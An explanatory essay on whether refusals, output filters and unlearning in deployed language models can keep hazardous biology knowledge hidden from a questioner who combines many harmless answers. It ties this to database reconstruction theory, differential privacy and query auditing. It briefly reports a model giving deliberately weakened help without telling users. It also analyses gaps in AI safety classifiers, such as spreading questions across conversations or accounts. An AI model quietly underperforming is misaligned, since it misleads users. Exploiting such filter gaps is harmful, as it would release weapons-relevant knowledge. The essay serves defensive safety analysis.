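# Can output filters keep removed knowledge hidden from an adaptive questioner?

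## What refusals, output filters and unlearning each do

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. A small part of what they learn is hazardous knowledge, which would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons. Developers try to keep this knowledge from users by having the system withhold answers or by removing the knowledge from the model. Tests of these safeguards often consist of a single question and answer, so they don't show whether several harmless answers can together reveal what the system withheld.

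With ordinary data, someone can sometimes combine permitted answers to work out a withheld fact. For example, a payroll system might never disclose one person's salary but still report a department's total pay. Someone who knows that one new colleague started on April 1, and that nobody else's pay changed, can subtract the March total from the April total to get the new colleague's salary, though neither answer broke the rule. Mathematicians have studied this problem closely for statistical databases. Their results must be applied to language models with care, because a model has no table of rows, and because withholding an answer leaves something very different behind than removing the knowledge does.

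### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A refusal is a trained response in which the model declines to answer a request. An output filter is a separate system that checks a request or a draft answer and blocks it or sends it elsewhere. Both hide knowledge but leave it in the weights, so a change of policy or a filter error is enough to expose it. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer holds certain knowledge or can no longer use it. Where that succeeds, a failed refusal or filter doesn't release the knowledge, and the remaining risk is that a user could work out the missing fact from the facts the model kept.

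Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a clear case of hiding knowledge rather than removing it. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model, with some safeguards lifted for the small group of approved users who get Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November versions, Mowshowitz (2026) still names Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two. The weights behind Fable are therefore capable of any biology that Mythos can do.

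People often use "removed" and "unlearned" more loosely, for both kinds of safeguard. The full title of *ICCU* (2026), for example, includes "In-Context Continual Unlearning via Pattern-Induced Refusal Rules". An in-context rule is text that the model reads along with the request. It makes the model decline but leaves its weights unchanged, so it counts as hiding under the definitions above. Someone relying on such a safeguard may see "unlearned" and assume that the model has nothing left to leak.

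### How a deployed filter handles a request

According to Anthropic, the filter on Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that run separately from Fable. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the job, and that several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a classifier. The checks also cover Fable's output, and a block can come before the reply starts or partway through it.

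Fable answers a request unless a classifier fires. If one does, the system runs the same request on a weaker model in the same conversation. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. For biology, the weaker model was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 was chosen because it is less capable in biology than Fable and so cannot help a malicious user as much. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a stop signal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

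Users can see when the switch happens. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with another restriction Fable had at launch, under which the model gave deliberately weakened help without telling the user. The help page now lists a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models among the requests that trigger the visible switch. Showing the switch is fairer to honest users, but it also lets every user see which requests triggered it.

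A fallback also differs from a refusal because it still gives the user an answer. The filter withholds the difference between the answer Fable could have given and the one Opus gives, which is much harder to identify than a missing salary.

### The safety margin and the August 2026 revision

Anthropic divides the requests a classifier may see into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use (work that could serve good or bad ends), very likely benign, and clearly benign. The classifier targets the first two. As a precaution, Anthropic also has it flag some requests in the very likely benign band, which it calls the safety margin.

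Biology needs a safety margin because the line between legitimate and dangerous research is hard to place. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as this kind of research, and Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know this.

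Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had found in its assessments that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else, and it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The block also affected people with everyday biology questions. Anthropic reported at the time that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure covers every subject and gives little idea of how often biology students were blocked.

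On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, to add detailed exceptions for benign uses. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research biology. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable can now handle far more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

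Anthropic has used the 85% figure for two different measures. In August it was the fall in biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* gave it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both measures mainly reflect harmless requests that the old classifier wrongly caught. Neither measures how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, or what someone could learn by combining answers. The revision lets Fable itself answer many more biology questions, which helps nearly everyone who asks them but also gives more material to anyone able to combine harmless answers into something harmful.

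Later versions have kept the design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the same biological safeguards as on Fable 5, but a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic chose the wider margin because the model had grown more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. The margin therefore depends on how much damage a miss could do as well as on how good the classifier is. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one model under two names, with strong biology safeguards on Fable. The 5.2 model card, quoted in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), reports that false positives have continued to fall since 5.1.

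### Testing a filter one prompt at a time

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio runs an outside test of such safeguards. Its benchmark, BioTIER (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), has 542 prompts sorted into three tiers of risk. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts by hand and checked them in three rounds of review.

| Tier | What it covers | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
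| Catastrophe Avoidance | Narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Research topics with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Refuse general users, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Answer |

For the top tier, they recommend that developers leave the material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, with refusal as only a second line of defence.

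The test measures the share of the 398 hazardous prompts that each model refuses and the share of the 144 benign prompts that it answers. Both measures are needed because a system that blocked everything would get a perfect refusal score. Each prompt goes to the model ten times, each time as a single message with no follow-up. If the model's interface returns a signal that a filter stopped the reply, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models vote on whether the reply contains the specific substance that the prompt asked for. A reply that contains it counts as an answer even if it includes warnings, while a reply that offers only generalities counts as a refusal.

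Across 52 models from ten developers, Marshall and colleagues measured refusal scores from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal score, answered only 76.3% of them, and the questions it wrongly declined clustered in themes close to the boundary between benign and hazardous requests. Other developers have also used the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 64.6% on the hazardous prompts and 97.2% on the benign ones, and cautions that a high refusal rate does not show the downsides of refusing legitimate biology requests.

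Safeguards change after release, so repeated runs have been informative. The refusal score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026. Over the same period, its refusals changed from replies in which the model itself declined to blocks at the interface, which SecureBio takes as a sign of a new or stricter filter around the model. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The model answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. That fits Anthropic's account of falling false positives, but the model still declined more than four in ten of the prompts that SecureBio thinks anyone should be able to ask.

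Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test multi-turn conversations, deliberate attempts to evade safeguards, or languages other than English, and that they did not score whether answers were accurate or useful. Their scoring also cannot distinguish between a model that has lost a piece of knowledge and offers generalities in its place, and one that still has the knowledge but declines to share it.

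The gap is wider for combined answers. BioTIER counts it as correct when a model answers a benign prompt, but its scoring doesn't assess what the 144 answers reveal together. A filter could handle every prompt correctly by this standard, and the combined answers might still reveal something it was meant to withhold. A score that adds up separate verdicts can't show whether they do, because that depends on the whole set.

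Research on removal also relies on another test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it as an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge, and researchers use it to evaluate both models and unlearning methods. It began with 4,157 questions and now has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The vocabulary is loose here too. *The WMDP Benchmark* refers to removing hazardous knowledge, whereas *ICCU* describes the same test as measuring whether a model can be kept from disclosing it. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question could mean either that the knowledge has been removed or that the model is not disclosing it.

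### The adaptive questioner

An adaptive questioner chooses each question in light of earlier answers and refusals, as the person with the payroll totals did on a small scale. Such a person may be able to ask many questions, draw on knowledge from outside the system, and use several accounts.

Spreading questions across conversations helps a questioner because a filter that checks each conversation separately never examines them all together. Fable's classifiers do better than a filter that checks single messages, because they review everything the model reads, including earlier turns of the conversation. They don't cover the user's other conversations unless stored memory brings them in. According to its help page, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that a classifier blocks before any output appears, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge slows a questioner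 down but doesn't limit what they can learn by combining permitted answers.

Outside knowledge is harder for the defender to handle. In the payroll example, the decisive fact, that one colleague started on April 1, never passed through the payroll system, so even a complete log of questions and answers would not contain it. The designer of the safeguard has to estimate what the questioner already knows, and if that estimate is too low, an answer that looked harmless may give the questioner the last fact they need.

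A questioner with several accounts can ask the March question from one and the April question from another, so that neither account's history contains both totals needed for the subtraction. Anthropic reports that distillation, the copying of a model's capabilities by training another model on its output, often runs through thousands of fake accounts. Those operators aren't after hazardous knowledge, but someone who was could use accounts the same way. Anthropic was already monitoring across prompts and accounts in 2025 because, it said, some behaviours "might appear violative only in aggregate". With Fable 5, it began requiring that customers' traffic be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Even a complete record of one company's traffic would cover only that company's models, and Marshall and colleagues found that at least one publicly available model would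 answer the great majority of the prompts that all such models should refuse.

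## How many harmless answers can rebuild a secret database

Suppose a company has 100 employees and its payroll system reports the total salary of any group of at least 50 people. Someone can work out one employee's salary by taking the total for all 100 and subtracting the total for the other 99. Statisticians call this differencing. The minimum group size doesn't prevent it, because both groups are far larger than 50.

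Adding a small error to each answer seems to protect individual salaries while keeping the totals useful. If the 100 salaries average $50,000, the payroll is $5 million. Suppose the system shifts each total by a random amount of up to $100,000 in either direction. That is 2% of the payroll, which is small enough for planning a budget. But the difference between two such totals can be wrong by up to $200,000, four times the average salary, so it reveals very little about the one employee counted in only one of them. The system also has to repeat the same error whenever it gets the same question, or a questioner could ask repeatedly and average the errors away. Bach (2020), in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*, calls this rule "same participants, same noise".

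With these precautions, no single answer or pair of answers reveals much. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a large number of such answers can still reveal almost the whole database, unless the errors are much larger than people had thought necessary.

### Asking every possible question

Dinur and Nissim reduced the problem to a database of n secret bits, one for each person. In the payroll case, a bit could be 1 if the person earns more than $60,000 and 0 otherwise. The questioner picks a subset of the people and asks how many of them have a 1. The system answers with the true count plus an error of at most E in either direction. The questioner knows E and who is in the database, and wants to work out the bits.

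Their first result covers a questioner who asks about all 2^n possible subsets. The questioner then looks for any list of n bits whose count for each subset is within E of the system's answer. The true list meets this condition, so at least one such list exists. They prove that every such list differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that any candidate list that fits the answers has at most 4E mistakes. Consider the people whose true bit is 1 but who have a 0 in the candidate. The questioner asked about every subset, including exactly this group. The true count for the group is its full size, while the candidate's count is zero. The system's answer is within E of both, so the two counts are at most 2E apart, and the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to the people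 whose true bit is 0 but who have a 1 in the candidate, so there are at most 4E mistakes altogether. The questioner doesn't need to know which groups these are, because the answers about them have already ruled out every candidate with more mistakes.

With n = 100 and E = 5, at most 20 bits can be wrong. If a candidate has a 0 for 11 people who all have a 1, their true count is 11, so the system's answer is at least 6. The candidate's count is 0, which is consistent only with an answer of at most 5, so the candidate is ruled out. A candidate with only 10 such mistakes could remain possible if the system answered 5. It could also have 10 mistakes in the other direction, which gives the limit of 20.

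Getting 80 bits out of 100 right isn't always impressive. If only ten employees earn more than $60,000, someone who guesses 0 for everybody gets 90 right without asking anything. The result means most when ones and zeros are roughly balanced, because guessing then gets only about half of them right. The guarantee also weakens as the errors grow, and at E = 25 it allows all 100 bits to be wrong. But at that level each count can be off by a quarter of the database, and Bach points out that this much noise would make the answers useless.

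Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues extend the result to secrets that are numbers rather than bits, so it applies to the payroll example. If the total for every possible group is within $100,000 of the truth, the errors in the reconstructed salaries add up to at most $400,000 across all 100 employees, an average of at most $4,000 each. The same noise that hid one salary from a single subtraction therefore does not protect most salaries from someone with enough answers.

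This method is impractical because it requires too many questions. A hundred people form about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, and a system that answered a billion questions a second would need some 40 trillion years to cover them all. When errors are as large as 5%, some of this work is unavoidable. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues describe a system that picks half of the people at random, calculates its answers from their data alone and scales up the results. In a large database, such a system can answer an enormous number of questions to within 5%, yet nobody can do better than guess about the people it left out. This prevents reconstruction of the whole database, but it is still a poor safeguard because the system can reveal everything about the people it picked.

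### A few thousand random questions

Dinur and Nissim's other main result needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The questioner asks about roughly n log² n random subsets. If the errors are well below √n, an efficient algorithm recovers almost all the bits. For 100 people, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 4,400 questions instead of 10^30. In the version that Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues present, the number of questions is a constant multiple of n, and the number of wrong bits is at most a constant multiple of E².

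The square root comes from the way random differences add up. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 400 people in a database of many thousands, with half of the mistakes in each direction. A random subset includes about half of those 400. Their effects on the candidate's count mostly cancel, typically leaving it off by around 10, which is half the square root of 400. That discrepancy shows the candidate is false if the system's errors never exceed 2, but not if they can reach 20. A candidate can therefore fit the answers to many random questions only if the number of people it is wrong about is not much larger than E², where E is the system's maximum error. When E is well below √n, that is a small part of a database of n people.

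For 100 people, √n is 10, or 10% of the database. For a million people, it is 1,000, or 0.1%. The larger the database, the smaller the relative error needed to defeat this method. An error of √n is also about the size of the uncertainty from random sampling, which many users of statistics already accept.

The questioner in this theorem isn't adaptive, because the subsets are random and no question depends on an earlier answer. Bach notes that the theorem can therefore apply to a fixed set of published tables with enough cells. An agency also can't avoid this exposure by publishing one noisy table and refusing all further questions. Anyone could work out answers from the table, so if it gave very accurate answers to too many questions, it would expose the database just as a query system would.

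Real systems don't let a questioner pick out rows by hand, as this model does, but Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues stress that a questioner can describe people instead of naming them, for example by asking how many people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August have the secret attribute. Earlier researchers proved that counts over small combinations of attributes like these are enough for reconstruction. Some other kinds of question, such as histograms, are much safer. Each person in a histogram falls into exactly one group, and an agency can publish the size of every group with errors far below √n and still protect the people counted.

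### Solving for the bits when some answers are badly wrong

Searching through all possible lists of n bits would take as long as asking every question. Dinur and Nissim's efficient algorithm avoids this search by allowing fractions. Each unknown bit can take any value from 0 to 1, and the values in each queried subset must add up to within E of the answer. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The algorithm then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

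This version assumes that no error exceeds E. If one does, the true list may no longer meet the conditions, and a system might try to exploit this by occasionally giving a wildly wrong answer. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, studied a linear program that withstands such errors. It finds the values that minimize the total discrepancy, summed over all the answers. The effect is like taking a median. If seven people measure a table and two write down nonsense, the middle measurement is still about right, whereas the average may be far off.

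They found that if fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong and the rest are exact, the program recovers the secret values perfectly, with overwhelming probability, from a number of questions proportional to n. If the remaining answers have small errors, the recovered values are off by a correspondingly small amount. Above 23.9%, someone who knows both the data and the questions can choose wrong answers that make the program fail.

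The threshold applies to questions that ask for weighted sums, with random weights drawn from a bell curve. Suppose a false list fits the answers at least as well as the true list. The true list fits the accurate answers perfectly, so the false list must fit the corrupted answers better by enough to offset its errors on the accurate ones. This requires the gaps between the two lists' predictions on the corrupted answers to add up to at least as much as the gaps on the accurate answers. The gaps also follow a bell curve, and in a large sample from a bell curve, the largest 23.9% of the values, ignoring sign, make up half the total. If the system corrupts a smaller share of the answers, the gaps on those answers almost never reach half the total, even when the system corrupts the answers with the largest gaps. The rest of the proof extends this from one false list to all of them at once.

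Earlier experiments had suggested that the program still worked when 30% or even 35% of the answers were wrong. Dwork and colleagues think this was probably because the experimenters hadn't chosen the errors to suit the data and the questions, so the errors did less damage. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues report that someone with unlimited computing time could reconstruct the database even if only 51% of the answers were nearly right. The limit is half, because a system could answer half of the questions from the true database and half from a decoy, leaving no way to tell which was which.

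Occasional false answers are therefore a weak defence against someone who can ask many questions, and they also mislead honest users. A system could withhold answers instead, but that raises separate problems.

### A test on a commercial system

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried the method on Diffix, a product that sits between an analyst and a confidential database. Its maker, Aircloak, wanted to let analysts ask unlimited questions and get answers with very little error, and advertised the product as compliant with EU data protection law. Diffix adds noise from a bell curve, with more noise for each extra condition in a question. It also hides small counts and blocks many ways of phrasing a query. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to researchers who could defeat the protection, and gave them complete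 copies of the data for analysis.

Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They started with the clients' ID numbers and tried to find out which loans had a certain status. They worked on four ranges of ID numbers, which held 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and asked 3,500 questions about each range. Each answer was a noisy count of the loans with that status in a nearly random subset. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, while any one loan could change a count by at most 1, so a single answer revealed little about any client. The linear program recovered the status of every loan in all four ranges. Aircloak verified the result and later reported that it had put fixes in place, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined them when they published.

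They also ran simulations to measure how many questions the method needs. With 100 rows and the same amount of noise, average accuracy over ten runs passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050, or 11.5 and 20.5 questions per secret bit. More noise lowered the accuracy only slightly at first. With 2,550 questions, accuracy dropped below 95% only when the noise's standard deviation reached 7. Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

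Neither theorem strictly covers this case. Dinur and Nissim assumed a maximum error, but noise from a bell curve has none. The 23.9% result is about weighted sums, but Diffix counted subsets. The method worked anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the exact assumptions of the proofs.

The questioner knew the ID numbers in advance and could ask unlimited questions. Knowing the ID numbers may not have been essential. In a further simulation, Cohen and Nissim used the same method to find out which of 100 possible ID numbers were in use, and it identified 11 of the 12 real ones with no false alarms. The unlimited questions mattered more. Average accuracy in the main simulation was still under 95% with fewer than 1,150 questions, so a limit on questions would have protected some of the rows.

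### Differential privacy

A system can limit how much each answer depends on any one person's data, instead of judging whether the answer looks harmless. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed this approach, called differential privacy, in 2006.

Let d and d′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. Let M be the procedure, including its random noise, that turns a database into an answer. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

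Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition must hold with d and d′ in either order. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and the strict form of the guarantee sets it to zero. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about whether the record was there or what was in it.

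For a count, a system can meet the strict form by adding noise from the Laplace distribution. The probability of this noise peaks sharply at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from it. One person changes a count by at most 1, so their record changes the probability of any answer by at most that factor. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which would ruin most counts in a database of 100 people but hardly matter in a count of 250,000.

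Outside knowledge doesn't weaken the guarantee. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) describes it as meaningful protection even against people who know the individuals well, whatever method they use. In the payroll example, a questioner who knew the new colleague's start date and every other salary would still learn very little about the colleague's salary from differentially private totals, because the noise has to be large enough to hide any one salary.

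The guarantee doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If salary statistics show that nearly every surgeon in a city earns more than $300,000, readers can infer that a surgeon who never took part in the survey probably does too. Differential privacy permits this because the statistics would be almost the same without any one surgeon's record. As Bach puts it, useful statistics always carry some risk of disclosing something about individuals.

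### Adding up the leakage

Each answer leaks a little information, and composition describes how those leaks add up. An ε-differentially private answer can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. If two such answers have independent noise, their factors multiply to e^(2ε). *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) gives the general rule that k such answers are together kε-differentially private at worst. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, the total is 10, so the maximum factor grows from 1.105 for one answer to e^10, or about 22,000, for all 100, which is too weak a guarantee to be of much use.

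Simple addition assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can and that all the leaks point the same way. Usually some of them point the wrong way and partly cancel. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this to prove a better bound, the advanced composition theorem, which *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) restates. In its standard form, k answers that are each ε-differentially private are together (ε′, δ)-differentially private, where

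ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.1 × √(2 × 100 × 13.8), or about 5.26. The second is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or about 1.05. The total is about 6.3 instead of 10. This reduces the factor from about 22,000 to about 550, but the guarantee now includes an allowance of one in a million.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Total ε by simple addition | Total ε by the advanced theorem (δ = 10⁻⁶) |
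|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

Both totals are valid upper limits, so a database owner can use whichever is smaller. With these settings, simple addition gives the smaller total for up to 34 answers. The advanced theorem also holds when each question depends on earlier answers, so its total still limits what an adaptive questioner can learn.

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total leakage to a sum of money. The owner sets the total and divides it among the answers. An answer with a larger share is more accurate but leaves less for the others. If the total is 1, leakage simply adds up across answers, and the owner splits it equally among 100 counts, then each count gets 0.01 and carries noise with a standard deviation of about 141.

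The problem is harder when the owner doesn't know how many questions are coming. Bach describes two usual approaches. The owner can cap the number of questions per user, or can give each answer half as much of the budget as the one before, so that the total never exceeds it. Halving lets the system keep answering indefinitely, but the answers soon become too noisy to be useful. With a budget of 1, the tenth answer gets 1/1024, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 1,450.

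Some sets of answers use less of the privacy budget than their number suggests. A whole histogram uses no more than a single count, because each person appears in only one of its groups. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues add that, for some kinds of question, a system can achieve differential privacy with only slightly more noise than the level at which reconstruction succeeds. In those cases, according to the theory, no safe system could give much more accurate answers.

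### How exposed are real statistics?

Critics generally accept the theorems but question whether the statistics that agencies publish meet the theorems' conditions, and whether a reconstructed record harms anyone. The largest test case is the US census.

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, wrote that the Dinur–Nissim theorem "sounded the death knell" for the methods that statistical agencies typically used. The Census Bureau had protected its 2010 tables mainly by swapping some details between records. It later simulated an attack on those tables, and the results led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

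Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, give the full account. The team rebuilt individual records from the published tables and then looked for matches in a separate file of the kind an outsider might hold. A match on block, sex and age linked the reconstructed race and ethnicity to a person in that file. (A block is the smallest area in census tables.)

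Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that many different sets of records fit the same tables and lead to different conclusions about who is who. He argues that to confirm an identification, the Bureau would have to prove either that only one reconstruction was possible or that most possible reconstructions agreed. Otherwise, he says, its matches are essentially random. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, likewise finds the theoretical Dinur–Nissim framework relevant but says it doesn't imply that every database has a unique reconstruction.

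That is correct, but the theorems don't require a unique reconstruction. In the example with n = 100 and E = 5, more than 10^20 lists differ from the true one in at most 20 places. Many of them might fit the answers, but every one that did would still be at least 80% right. The number of possible reconstructions is a poor guide to how much they differ from one another, which is what matters.

The answers can also determine some rows but not others. Suppose a questioner learns that two people in a team of three earn more than $60,000, and that exactly one of the first two does. Either of the first two could be that person, so two reconstructions fit, but the third person earns more than $60,000 in both.

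The privacy researcher Desfontaines reports in *Research highlights* that Abowd and colleagues found only one reconstruction that fits the census tables in 70% of blocks. These blocks are home to more than 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. The finding is compatible with Muralidhar's, since a few ambiguous blocks are enough to give a larger area a vast number of possible reconstructions. It also provides the proof of uniqueness he demanded, but only for those 70% of blocks. In the blocks where the other two-thirds of the population live, more than one reconstruction fits the tables.

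Even an exactly reconstructed record doesn't include a name, so the attack also depends on how good the outsider's file is. A correct match may still reveal nothing that a guess wouldn't. Where almost everyone on a block is the same race, guessing that race will usually be right, but it will be wrong for people who differ from their neighbours. The Bureau's team reports that its high success rates for vulnerable groups came entirely from the presence of those people's data in the published tables. Desfontaines also cites a study by Steed, Qing and Wu in which public statistics could reveal which households in subsidised housing were breaking occupancy rules and so risked eviction.

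Later work has also weakened the objection that an outsider can't know which reconstructed records are correct. Dick, Dwork and colleagues showed how to rank the records by how likely they are to be correct. Liu, Xiao and colleagues weakened another objection, that small releases are safe because they leave too many possibilities open, by showing that even a limited set of statistics can prove some facts about individuals. Desfontaines, who summarises both papers, runs a consultancy that sells privacy audits, but the results he cites are other people's work.

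*A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) provides a real example besides the census. It used Brazil's published trade data to re-identify some transactions with certainty, including 28 in the city of Ouro Branco worth $24.6 million. These are selected examples from one country, so they show that such exposure happens but not how common it is.

Another part of the dispute is how much accuracy to give up for privacy. Bach, who works at the EU's statistical office, argues that strict differential privacy is too demanding for a census. The strict form requires noise with no upper limit. If the noise were limited, certain answers would be possible only with a person's record in the data, and those answers would reveal that the record was there. Unlimited noise is usually small but occasionally very large. At ε = 0.1, about 0.7% of counts would be off by more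 than 50. In a publication with a million cells, that is thousands of counts, some of them for villages with fewer than 50 people. Bach prefers limited noise in a fixed set of tables that the agency has checked in advance. His approach gives up the strict guarantee and relies on the agency's own analysis of the likely attacks.

The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bans adding noise to any new statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy. The preferred method is now coarsening, such as rounding or grouping ages into ranges, and withholding figures is a last resort. The Census Bureau says the order responds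 to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, replies that the Bureau had chosen differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped the simulated attack, it damaged the data least. APDU, an association of data users, predicts in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

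The theorems don't rule out the new policy, because an agency can also protect people by publishing fewer and coarser figures. But they do imply that if the Bureau publishes tables as detailed as those of 2010 without noise, they will be open to the same reconstruction. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Before releasing it, the Bureau could check it as its own researchers checked the 2010 tables, by counting the people for whom only one reconstruction fits.

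## What a refusal to answer reveals

Instead of adding noise, a database can also protect people by answering most questions exactly and refusing those that would expose somebody. But a question that is harmless alone may be revealing after several others, as Dobkin, Jones and Lipton pointed out in *Secure Databases* in 1979. Query auditing therefore keeps a record of every past question and answer. A program called the auditor works out what the answer to each new question would reveal in combination with that record, and refuses if it would expose a protected value. In the payroll example, the auditor could report the total for all 100 employees but would then refuse the total for 99 of them.

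In *Query Auditing*, a university lecture, Shmatikov distinguishes between offline and online auditing. Offline auditing checks a finished list of questions and answers to find out whether a breach has already happened. Online auditing decides whether to answer each question as it arrives, so it can prevent a breach. Running the offline check before every answer is not enough for an online auditor, because the questioner can also learn from refusals.

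### Auditing totals

For totals of ordinary numbers, the check uses linear algebra. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) describes Audit Expert, a system that turns each question into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person the total includes. A questioner can add or subtract rows, or multiply them by constants, and do the same to the answers. The answers reveal someone's salary if and only if some combination of rows leaves a single one and zeros everywhere else. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure, finds such a row if it exists.

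Suppose a questioner asks for the total salary of A and B, then of B and C, then of A and C. The first two totals don't reveal anyone's salary, even together. The third would reveal all three salaries, because adding it to the first total and subtracting the second gives twice A's salary. The auditor therefore answers the first two questions and refuses the third.

That refusal reveals nothing about what anyone earns. The auditor checked only who was in each group, so it would have refused whatever the three salaries were. Other kinds of question are harder to audit this way, because whether an answer exposes someone can depend on the answer itself.

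### How a refusal can give away the answer

The standard example, which Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, combines a total with a maximum. Suppose a questioner asks for the total of three employees' bonuses and is told $15,000. The questioner then asks for the largest bonus. The auditor looks up the true answer, finds that it would reveal an employee's bonus, and refuses.

The questioner can work out why the auditor refused. The largest bonus can't be less than 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. If it were more than 5, say 9, the answer would show that somebody got 9 but not who, and the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. So the largest bonus must be exactly 5, which means all three are 5, and the questioner has learned from the refusal everything the auditor was trying to hide.

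Deng gives an example that uses only maximums. A questioner who knows that the largest of four bonuses is 10 asks for the largest of the first three. If one of those three people got 10, the auditor can say so without exposing anyone. If none of them did, answering would reveal that the fourth person got 10, so the auditor refuses, but the questioner can infer the same thing from the refusal.

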